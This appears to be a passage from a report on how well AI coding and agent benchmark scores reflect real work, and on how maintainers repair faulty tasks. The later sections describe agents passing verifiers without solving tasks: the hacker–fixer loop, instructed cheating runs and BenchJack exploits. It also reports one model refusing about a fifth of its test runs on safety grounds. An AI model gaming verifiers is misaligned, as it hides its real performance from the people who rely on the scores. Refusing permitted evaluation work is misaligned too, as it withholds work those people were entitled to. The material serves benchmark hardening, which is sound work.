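These scores are weak evidence that Meta's model is the best coder of the four, even though it ranks first. Its lead over OpenAI's model is about one and a half tasks on a benchmark of 113. Even the eight-point gap between first and last is no larger than the approximate margin of error on a single score. The developers also used different and only partly disclosed set-ups, so part of any gap could come from the harness.

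Other benchmarks had conflicting scores for the same model.

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's figure | Meta's figure |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Anthropic and Meta both report a higher AutomationBench score for Opus 5 than for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Meta's scores are about twice as high as Anthropic's. A reader who took the Opus 5 score from Anthropic and the Sol score from Meta would wrongly conclude that Sol led by 20 points. Marie suggests that the companies used different benchmark versions, harnesses, tools, budgets or scoring.

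Developers also mix figures this way. Google disclosed that most of its scores for rivals came from those companies' own reports, and that it had copied the OSWorld figure for Opus 5 from Anthropic's announcement. Meta said it drew on official leaderboards and other developers' disclosures. Marie infers that OpenAI did the same, because one row of its table repeats four of Anthropic's numbers in order.

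Copying a published score saves money and avoids testing a rival's model in an unfamiliar harness. It can be fairer than a new test if the conditions match. But a company may tune the set-up for its new model and compare the result with older scores that rivals got at lower effort. This can favour the new model even without selective reporting.

### What is known about buyers

Ganhotra argues that such scores influence purchases, and cites a survey of 100 enterprise chief information officers (CIOs) in which benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. The survey appears to be *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm surveyed 100 CIOs in 15 industries and spoke to more than two dozen buyers.

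The survey gives Ganhotra only limited support. Wang, Xu and colleagues say that companies increasingly use outside benchmarks as an "initial filter", much as they use the research firm Gartner's charts rating software suppliers, but they do not quantify this trend in their discussion. The only example they name is LM Arena, where the public votes on answers, so the survey does not show that coding scores such as SWE-bench Verified drive purchases. They also stress that buyers still rely on internal tests and feedback from developers, and quote one buyer as saying "you still need to assess yourself."

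The people surveyed may not be typical buyers either. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, a report on the next survey in the series, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) explain that an outside company picked the respondents from its own database and not at random, so the survey may over-represent companies that are advanced in using AI. If Andreessen Horowitz recruited respondents in the same way in 2025, the earlier results have the same weakness. Wang, Kahl and Xu also disclose that the firm invests in OpenAI.

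Interviews with a small group give a better picture of how people use scores. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy who had used benchmarks or decided against using them. People in all three fields were comfortable using scores to compare models. Academics generally accepted scores as measures of research progress, while people in product and policy work often found them inadequate for important decisions. A low score could stop a company from deploying a model, but a high score did not guarantee deployment. The researchers recruited some participants through their own contacts and held the interviews in September 2024, before agents were in wide use.

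*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) studied teams that had built agents for real use. In its case studies, 75% of the teams evaluated their agents without a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected results). They relied on user feedback, monitoring the agent at work, and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. The other five teams built their own benchmarks. These findings cover only how teams evaluated finished agents, and the teams may still have consulted a public leaderboard when choosing the underlying model.

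Buyers also weigh scores against other considerations. CIOs told Wang, Xu and colleagues that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy, and one said that all the models now performed well enough for most tasks. In the 2026 survey, 65% of companies preferred to buy from an established supplier when they could, because of trust, easier integration and simpler purchasing. For many of these companies, a difference of a few points on a leaderboard would probably not change what they buy.

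There is less evidence about investors. Eriksson and colleagues cite several works that describe benchmark scores as marketing aimed at customers and investors, but those works are about how companies promote themselves and do not establish how much weight investors give the scores.

### What "70% on SWE-bench Verified" tells a buyer

Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's sales deck, concludes that the model can handle bug triage, and reorganizes a team around it. The table lists some conclusions the director might draw.

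| Conclusion | Does the score support it? |
|---|---|
| The vendor's system passed about 350 of 500 tasks | Yes, if the vendor ran all 500 and counted one attempt at each |
| The model can fix some real bugs in open-source projects | Probably, although it may have remembered some of the answers |
| It is better at these tasks than a system that scored 40% | Very probably, if the set-ups were similar |
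| It is better than a system that scored 68% | No. Run-to-run variation or a different harness could produce a two-point gap |
| It is one of the best models available | No. The best score was already above 80% by early 2026 |
| The other 30% of the tasks are too hard for it | No. OpenAI's reviewers judged at least 82 of the 500 tasks flawed, so some failures may be correct solutions |
| It will fix 70% of the company's bugs | No. The company's code is private, and its bug reports may be less clear |
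| It can take over bug triage | No. The benchmark does not test triage |

The last row shows the director's main mistake. Triage means deciding which reports describe real bugs, which are urgent and who should deal with them. Every SWE-bench task starts with a report that developers have already accepted and resolved, so the model never has to make those decisions, and even an accurate score of 100% would not show that it could.

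The vendor may also have scored its 70% with a different harness from the one it sells. Even a fair test of the product would not show the director what it costs to run or whether a reviewer would accept its code.

### Scores as a first filter

The director in this example skips a step that many buyers say they take. Andreessen Horowitz's CIOs described using benchmarks to narrow the field and then running their own trials. This is a sensible use of an imperfect score, because a company can't test every model on the market and a shortlist only has to include one that suits it. If contamination or a well-tuned harness has inflated a score, the trial should expose the problem before the company commits to a model.

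A trial can't correct the opposite error, rejecting a good model because of its low score, because a company doesn't try models it has rejected. In the interviews by Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, low scores influenced decisions more than high ones. A model can score low because of false fails, a tight memory limit or an unsuitable harness, and a buyer who filters strictly would never discover this. Buyers can reduce this risk with a generous cut-off. In Anthropic's experiment, the most extreme difference in computing resources changed scores by six points, so a company that tries only the top-scoring model takes a much larger risk than one that tries every affordable model within six points of it.

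A company's own trial uses more relevant tasks, but it may have too few to show which product is better. Suppose a company tests two products on the same 30 tasks and their results differ on six. One product would have to win all six for a sign test to give a *p* below 0.05, since a split of five to one gives a *p* of about 0.22. Many trials are probably less systematic than this, given how few teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* had a fixed set of test tasks. A/B tests and monitoring can provide much larger samples, but only after the company has deployed the product.

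Buyers told Wang, Xu and colleagues that switching models had become harder as they built agents, because they had written pages of instructions for one model and would have to rework and test them for another. A company that used a leaderboard to choose its first model may therefore keep that model long after the ranking has changed.

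## Comparing scores with results outside the test

A company that picks a model from a leaderboard assumes that a higher-scoring model will do better at the company's own work. A study of criterion validity tests this assumption by comparing scores with an outcome the benchmark does not measure, such as whether a software project accepts a model's code.

### Patches that pass and patches that people accept

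On SWE-bench Verified, a model's patch (its change to the code) passes if the tests succeed. In a real project, a maintainer also has to agree to merge it into the shared code. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches by five AI models. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks, and METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

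Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores on average, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests.

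Some of the rejected patches were false passes because they broke other code or did not fix the problem. Others worked, which was all the benchmark required, but the maintainers rejected them because they were badly written.

METR also converted both measures into time horizons (the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time), which gives a rough check on whether the tests and the maintainers rank models similarly.

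| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but is tied for last in the maintainers' reviews, which found its code quality much weaker than that of Anthropic's models. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.46, but with five models only a perfect match would be statistically significant. METR warns that these estimates extrapolate beyond the data, and regards only the large difference in overall level between the columns as robust.

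The agents were at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, which a small check found to be wrong for one task out of 27. OpenAI's audit suggests the assumption could be wrong more often, since most of the 82 flawed tasks it found had tests that reject good solutions. If maintainers would have accepted some of those solutions, the true gap is smaller than 24 points, though they would have to accept many to close it.

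Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent, has since turned maintainers' standards into a benchmark called FrontierCode. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each writing tasks and marking schemes for it. This should make scores better reflect whether projects would accept the code. But if developers start training for those marking schemes, somebody will need to check FrontierCode scores against real merges too.

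### Timing developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39% longer). Leading models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, so the result surprised METR and other experts. The trial tested tools that developers have long since replaced.

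METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers both estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for that reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The tasks and people missing from the data are probably the ones that AI helps most, so the real speed-up was probably larger.

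These trials compare working with AI to working without it, not one model with another, so even a flawless version would not show what ten more points on a benchmark are worth. Surveys are easier to run but no more convincing. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast. Respondents also recalled that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial involved different groups, and value is different from speed, but the mismatch is still a good reason not to use self-reports as the criterion.

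### Changing the model and keeping the people

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to do short professional tasks with one of 13 models or without one. For each year later that a model was released, the time per task fell by about 8%.

The quality of people's work, by contrast, did not rise with stronger models. On analysis and writing tasks, expert graders gave people working with a model an average of about 4.35 out of 7, whichever model they had, and gave the strongest models' unaided answers more than 6. People improved weak models' drafts but made the best models' drafts worse. A benchmark grades the unaided answer, so it would have shown a gain in quality that did not appear in the work people produced. Merali related the results to release dates and training compute, not to benchmark scores.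 Participants had only a text chatbot, and the tasks took about 26 minutes.

A US export control directive accidentally created a more direct test on June 12, 2026, when it cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most Fable 5 users fell back on Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) tracked the code changes that 297 Fable 5 users proposed on GitHub before, during and after the suspension. Hua compared these users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5, to cancel out anything that affected everyone on a given day.

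Access to Fable 5 raised the share of changes merged within seven days by 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also examined five ordinary model upgrades, in which the newer models had gained between 5 and 18 points on SWE-Bench Pro. The merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2), and the number of merged changes per week rose by 2.4% (−4.9% to +10.2%).

The paper's title claims more than these results support. Fable 5's users were getting 92.7% of their changes merged before its release, so no model could have added more than 7.3 points, and the interval includes gains of more than half that. In a sample of 2,019 changes, 95% had been merged by their own authors. A merge therefore shows that a developer was satisfied, but it is weak evidence about quality or how many hours the work took.

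Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give agents work the older model could already do. If so, SWE-Bench Pro might measure performance on harder work quite well and still not predict this outcome. The benchmark's broken tests are another possible explanation.

Epoch AI found signs of rising output in the public code of OpenAI's Codex. On a small but growing share of working days, an engineer on the project produced changes that AI models estimated would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. The analysis had no comparison group.

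### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, mostly past work by freelancers on Upwork. The projects include product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the brief and the input files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

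The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results up to July 2026. The last figure below comes from Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

| Published | Agent | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
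| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The rise is far too large to be chance, but some of it may come from the set-up. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, professional software and a second agent to criticize their drafts. It also set a budget of $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models.

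The index is closer to paid work than most tests, but it is still a benchmark, and no client paid for the agents' work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require contact with a client, and the final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. They report that evaluators agreed with one another over 94% of the time, but when only 2.5% of projects succeed, two evaluators who approved projects at random at that rate would agree about 95% of the time. Scale AI, which helped create the index and runs its human evaluations, also sells training data to AI developers.

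### Did ordinary benchmarks foretell the rise?

Benchmark scores did not predict how much freelance work agents could complete. In late 2025, the best models solved more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best agent completed 2.5% of a set of freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues argued at the time that existing benchmarks offered limited insight into the automation of work.

Scores indicated the direction of change better than its size. The top score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, and over roughly the same period the best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. Anyone who inferred from the coding gains that agents were improving more widely was right, but could not have worked out from the scores by how much. The size of one model's lead over another also depends heavily on the measure, as the comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 shows.

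| Measure | Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 10.8 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 1.6 points |
| Remote Labor Index | 7.5 points |
| Changes merged on GitHub | 1.4 points (−1.4 to +4.3) |

The lead on Terminal-Bench is small because, according to Hua, Fable 5 refused about a fifth of its runs on safety grounds and Opus 4.8 took them over.

Time horizons would not have helped much either. They are based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, but the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on the index did not fall as projects got longer. Agents still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

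Even a predictor built for this index overestimated the rates of new models. The Center for AI Safety tuned an AI judge to match human verdicts on four earlier agents, then applied it to two newer ones. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so in Koyejo's terms it was useful as a compass but not as a certificate.

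*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar gap between how models rank and how well they perform. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models that lead its combined index of benchmark scores. This is the judgment of one small employer, but the evaluators knew the work well.

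### One ability behind many scores

The strongest evidence for scores is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. A defect in one test should not affect the others, so a model that does well on all of them probably has some real advantage. For example, *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) used AI-generated tests for individual occupations to predict scores on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, and found an average rank correlation of 0.67. General capability measures also predicted GDPval scores to some extent, but the occupational tests did as well or better in most cases.

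A latent-factor model uses such correlations to estimate an ability that nobody observes directly. In the simplest version, each score is the ability multiplied by a number called a loading, plus an error specific to that test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. If the correlation is 0.72 between tests 1 and 2, 0.63 between tests 1 and 3, and 0.56 between tests 2 and 3, the only positive loadings that fit are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The model estimates ability as a weighted average of the three scores, with the most weight on test 1.

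Averaging scores from several benchmarks improves prediction because errors specific to each test partly cancel. If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.6, the average of ten has a correlation of 0.75 with a benchmark outside that group.

Epoch AI's combined index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, builds on item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. A standard form of the model is:

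expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Software finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests.

The curve is flat at both ends, which may explain why ordinary benchmarks predicted so little about performance on freelance work. The table shows how one model's scores on an easy test and a hard one change as its capability grows, with *a* set to 1.

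| Gain in capability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 97% | 16% |
| 3.3 | 99% | 41% |

The hard test's scores are similar to those on the Remote Labor Index, while the easy test is close to saturation and its scores barely change. These gains fit the index because of how they were constructed, so the match is not evidence that one ability produced both.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, identifies a problem with simpler factor models. Larger language models do better on almost everything, so the main factor is often a stand-in for size. Kearns's structured capabilities model includes size explicitly, as an influence on several separate capabilities. Those capabilities determine the scores, apart from measurement error.

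Kearns fitted this model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. It described the data more simply than ordinary factor models did, and it predicted results on tests left out of the fitting more accurately than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to model size. These findings support combining scores with some care, but they do not show that the estimated capabilities predict anything outside benchmarks.

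### Other reasons for scores to move together

Contamination could also make scores on different benchmarks correlate. If a developer's training data contains answers to many public benchmarks, its model will score higher on all of them. Training on tasks that resemble a benchmark could have the same effect, because a developer that buys practice tasks in the style of one coding benchmark will probably raise its model's scores on other coding benchmarks too. A factor model counts only variation specific to one test as error, so an advantage shared across many tests becomes part of the ability estimate.

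In the earlier example, the scores on ten benchmarks have correlations of 0.6 with one another. If ability alone causes those correlations, the average score has a correlation of 0.97 with ability. If half of the shared variation comes from preparation unrelated to ability, that figure falls to 0.68, even though the benchmark scores look the same. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind could raise it only to 0.71.

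Results from outside that set of benchmarks can help distinguish between the explanations. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, and people judge the work, so leaked answers to public benchmarks probably don't explain the rise in its scores. Shared training targets are harder to rule out, because vendors now sell graded professional tasks to the developers whose models it tests.

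A stronger check would set each model's combined score in advance, then compare those scores with accepted work or time saved across many models. The Center for AI Safety's July chart covers only eight models, so a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant.

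## Repairs that have been tried: what maintainers can do

Few benchmark maintainers can compare scores with accepted work across many models, but they control their tasks, their verifiers and what they publish alongside a score. Before release, they can review tasks more strictly and attack them. Afterward, they can repair faulty tasks, replace old ones and tell readers what they found. Several teams have measured the effects of such repairs, and some of the repairs made verifiers reject correct work more often.

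### Reviewing a task before release

Bercovich's review practice starts with the instruction, which an author should write by hand and keep to about two paragraphs. Both the instruction and the tests should concern the result, not the method. These rules take almost no effort to follow, though Bercovich gives no figures on how many defects they prevent.

Reading failed trajectories takes more work. Bercovich suggests running an agent five times and looking for what the failures have in common. If the agent does reasonable work each time and then fails the same test, the test may be faulty. Sometimes the common cause is a real weakness in the model. GPT-5, for instance, tended to open files in an interactive text editor it could not operate, and got stuck. When the cause is unclear, a reviewer can turn the agent's recorded commands into an alternative solution and go through it step by step.

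The last check is a trial run in which maintainers ask the agent to cheat. Bercovich also suggests showing agents an outline of the tests to see whether they pass more often than expected. A trial run takes little effort, but a clean result is weak evidence that the verifier is sound, because whether an attack succeeds depends heavily on which model attempts it and what that model can see.

The rubric for Terminal-Bench 3, which reviewers use to accept or reject tasks, contains similar rules. A task must grade the outcome, so it cannot require a particular text editor unless the restriction prevents cheating. Authors may use a language model as the judge only in rare cases, and must show that it essentially never makes a mistake, for example by showing that several different models always reach the same verdict. However, models that agree may share an error. The rubric also excludes most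 problems that an average undergraduate could solve in a few days.

Maintainers keep adding criteria to the rubric. SkillsMP's *update-rubric*, a copy of one of the project's working files, describes how they propose a new one after a review reveals a fault that could recur in other tasks.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers called for contributions with the aim of collecting 100 tasks on which the best model would score no more than 30%. Version 3.0 was live by July 23, 2026, with 74 tasks and a top score of 34.4%. A smaller set gives less precise scores. Even if the 74 tasks were a random sample, a score of 34% would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

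Each task in version 3.0 went through human review, automatic checks and a language-model judge. The maintainers also ran the reference solution, a frontier agent and an agent told to cheat. The verifier now runs in its own container, an isolated environment that receives only the files the agent produced. Zeng and colleagues tested a similar separation, and their results suggest that it blocks many attacks on shared software but does not fix weak tests.

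Terminal-Bench 3.0 allows agents to use the internet but tells them not to look for solutions to the specific task. Terminal-Bench calls this instruction "surprisingly effective", and Poolside had a similar experience with its own models. The instruction is easy to add, but it works only on models that obey it.

### How the hacker–fixer loop works

A trial run can expose a shortcut, but somebody still has to close it without blocking honest solutions. Zhong and colleagues automated the whole process with three language-model agents: a hacker, a fixer and a solver. Each round of their hacker–fixer loop has three steps:

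1. The hacker tries to pass the verifier without solving the task. It gets up to three attempts, and the loop ends if they all fail.
2. The fixer studies the successful attack and edits a copy of the verifier to reject it. If the fixer decides that the hacker actually solved the task, it leaves the verifier alone.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly with the patched verifier. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and gives the fixer a record of the failure.

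The loop runs for up to ten rounds because many tasks have several shortcuts, and closing one leaves the others open. In most rounds, the hacker can read the verifier, which helps a weaker model find attacks that a stronger one might find without reading the verifier. Fixers can also share patches to software that many tasks use.

The loop includes a solver because a fixer could otherwise stop every attack by making the verifier reject everything. But the solver must be able to do the task. Zhong and colleagues started with 100 Terminal-Bench tasks and dropped 23 that the solver could not pass in up to four attempts. On a benchmark designed to be too hard for the best models, this rule could exclude most tasks. Maintainers can instead give the solver the reference solution, but it may then be less likely to try an unusual approach that a bad patch would block.

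### Fewer successful attacks, but also fewer honest passes

Zhong and colleagues first tested the loop on KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast code for graphics chips. They collected 15 published attack strategies and had Gemini 3.1 Pro use them in 133 attacks. They also had Gemini attack the verifier without hints and try to solve the task legitimately.

| KernelBench verifier | Published attacks that succeeded | Gemini's own attacks that succeeded | Honest solutions accepted |
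|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| After the loop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After the loop and a further correction | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The second row shows why the solver matters. To save time on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues used the reference solution instead of a solver agent. The fixer blocked a standard method of loading custom code that the task's instructions demonstrate. The reference solution does not use that method, so it still passed and the mistake went unnoticed.

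They then showed a fixer one honest solution that had failed and asked it for the smallest change that would let the solution pass. The fixer relaxed two restrictions, and the verifier accepted honest solutions again without letting any of the test attacks through. The claim that the loop stopped attacks while still accepting honest solutions therefore depends on this later correction.

The finding that no attacks succeeded is also limited in scope. Zhong and colleagues ran the attacks on one task, although all the KernelBench tasks they used share the same verifier. They counted an attack as successful only if the verifier recorded at least a twelvefold speedup, so cheating may still produce smaller gains.

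Sharing patches and seeing the verifier both helped, and 52% of the published attacks still succeeded without either. When both were used, the final verifier for the tested task included patches that fixers had developed for 13 other tasks.

Terminal-Bench was harder to protect because its tasks and tests vary much more. This time, the loop had a proper solver agent.

| Result on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks | Original verifiers | Patched verifiers |
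|---|---|---|
| Known attacks that succeeded | 50% | 39% |
| Gemini's own attacks that succeeded | 39% | 17% |
| Tasks on which at least one of Gemini's three attacks succeeded | 56% | 30% |
| Honest attempts accepted | 76% | 65% |

The solver did not prevent all the damage, because it tries each patch only once and might not use the approach that the patch blocks. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a test that compares some of the program's calculations with a reference. The test catches faked results, but it also rejects honest solutions that change what the model optimizes.

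The value of this trade depends on how often models take shortcuts. Suppose a model really solves 60% of the tasks, the original verifiers accept all of its correct solutions, and the patched ones reject a seventh of them, as the fall from 76% to 65% implies. Suppose also that 56% of the tasks it doesn't solve are hackable before the patches and 30% afterward.

| How often the model takes an available shortcut | Score with original verifiers | Score with patched verifiers |
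|---|---|---|
| One time in 20 | 61% | 52% |
| Every time | 82% | 63% |

The patches make a nearly correct score eight points too low for the model that seldom cheats, but they remove most of a 22-point error for the model that always cheats. The example may overstate the harm, since some of the attempts that the patched verifiers rejected could have been wrong. Still, a maintainer should measure honest passes before and after hardening a verifier, and read a sample of the solutions that stopped passing.

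Cost is not much of an obstacle. Zhong and colleagues estimate that they spent about $5,000 on model calls for all their hardening runs and tests, or less than $30 for each of the 177 tasks in the two experiments. This excludes the cost of the eight graphics processors they used for about 48 hours.

### Designs that patches cannot save

Wang and colleagues at Berkeley tried a similar loop with BenchJack, their tool for attacking whole benchmarks. BenchJack found an exploit, a coding agent patched the benchmark, and BenchJack attacked again. One round of patches stopped almost all the original exploits. But when BenchJack searched for new exploits, its success rate had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were among those still easy to exploit.

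Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the original designs. If the agent and the grader share a running program, a patch can block one way of interfering with the grader, but the agent can look for another. Benchmarks that already separated the two and used predictable scoring were easier to protect. Maintainers of the other benchmarks would have to rebuild the evaluation software, as Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since done by moving its verifier.

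Patching worked well on four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro. After three rounds of patches, BenchJack could hack fewer than 10% of the tasks on each, and none on WebArena or OSWorld. These results are encouraging, but the same tool both found the flaws and checked the repairs, so another attacker might still succeed. Wang and colleagues also don't report alongside these figures how often honest solutions were accepted, and KernelBench showed that a hack rate of zero means little without that information.

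They also offer benchmark designers a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions on matters such as isolation, permissions and scoring. It would be most useful at the start of a project, when the designers can still change where the verifier runs.

### Repairing Terminal-Bench 2.0

Some defects appear only after release. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had unusually thorough reviews, but within months its public trackers contained more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the maintainers investigated and produced version 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks.

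One AI agent collected evidence about each task from its files, earlier runs and users' complaints. A second classified any defect and proposed a repair. A third challenged the diagnosis and ran the reference solution. The agents could only propose changes, and human maintainers decided which ones to accept.

Buchanan and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that the agents flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that the maintainers repaired. This result overstates the agents' accuracy, because their findings had helped determine which tasks needed repair. The agents did better on 34 tasks from a different collection, where human reviewers confirmed 12 of their 14 flags but also found defects that the agents had missed, including a wrong reference answer.

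The repaired tasks had three kinds of defect, and some tasks had more than one.

| Defect | Tasks affected | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction and the verifier disagree | 16 | Change one to match the other |
| Something outside the task changed after release | 12 | Remove the dependency or fix its version |
| The time, memory or other resources are too limited | 8 | Allow at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and verifier need |

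The second row is the best evidence that maintenance has to continue. Those 12 tasks broke because a software package, website or online service changed, and no review before release could have found the problem. This kind of defect is easy to detect because it stops the reference solution from passing. A maintainer can find it by running every reference solution on a schedule.

Mismatches between the instruction and the verifier require more judgment to repair. In one task, the verifier checked that a database file stayed byte-for-byte identical, but the instruction did not include this requirement. The maintainers added it to the instruction, though they could have dropped it from the verifier instead. Either repair would have made the task fair, but each would have produced a slightly different test of ability.

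### Higher scores and a similar ranking

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents (combinations of a model and a harness) on both versions. Most scored higher on version 2.1. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, about 12 points, and moved up three places. A line fitted to all 19 results gives:

score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

An agent that scored 66% on version 2.0 should therefore score about 71% on version 2.1. A company that required at least 70% would reject the same agent on version 2.0 and accept it on version 2.1. Anyone who compared a rival's score on 2.0 with a new score on 2.1 would likewise see a gain of four or five points from the repairs alone.

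The agents' ranking changed much less. Spearman's rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958 (95% interval 0.881 to 0.979). This fits the earlier score formula, in which errors that affect every agent equally change the scores but not the ranking.

A correlation of 0.958 still leaves room for movement. Without ties, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × *S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of agents and *S* is the sum of the squares of the number of places each one moved. With 19 agents, a correlation of 0.958 means that *S* is 48. For example, twelve agents could each have moved two places while the other seven stayed where they were. The agents also covered a wide range of ability, which makes a high correlation more likely because very weak agents are unlikely to overtake very strong ones.

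The version 2.0 rankings are therefore still useful for separating agents that were far apart, but not for choosing between those that were close together. Some of the movement may also be ordinary variation between runs.

Time limits still affected scores after the tasks were repaired. More than half of failed attempts on version 2.1 ended because the agent ran out of time. With the normal limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared. Codex had mainly helped the model work faster, which matters to many customers but is different from helping it solve more problems.

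### Version numbers, rescoring and retirement

A repair can raise a score by 12 points, so a score without a version number is hard to interpret. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboards* page gave each major version its own ranking and accepted only runs that used the named version. Buchanan and colleagues want maintainers to go further by numbering every release, recording exactly which version of each task each release contains, and publishing what changed.

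Another problem is that old results stop being comparable each time the maintainers fix something. Terminal-Bench 3.0 makes old results cheaper to update by saving the files that each agent produced. If the maintainers correct only a verifier, they can grade the saved files again without paying to rerun the model. This will not work if they change the instruction, the environment or the time limit, since the agent might have acted differently. Many of the repairs in version 2.1 changed one of these, so those tasks would have needed new runs. Version 3.0 also gives each task its own version number, so the maintainers can rerun only the tasks that changed.

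Repairs cannot make an easy benchmark difficult again, and they may bring it closer to saturation by letting more correct solutions pass. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page lists the benchmark as archived, with GPT-6 Astra in first place at 87.4%. Version 3.0 separated some strong models more clearly. For example, Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on version 3.0.

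Maintainers can archive a leaderboard to show readers that it is no longer a good guide to the newest models, while keeping old results available. Retirement works less well when nobody has properly audited the replacement, as OpenAI discovered after recommending SWE-Bench Pro. A maintainer could avoid this problem by running both benchmarks for a few months and auditing the new one before closing the old one.

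### Public, private and newly written tasks

Publishing a benchmark lets outsiders find its defects, but it also lets the tasks and answers get into training data. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content includes the questions, answers and scoring rules. The design is the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, together with the evidence that it does so.

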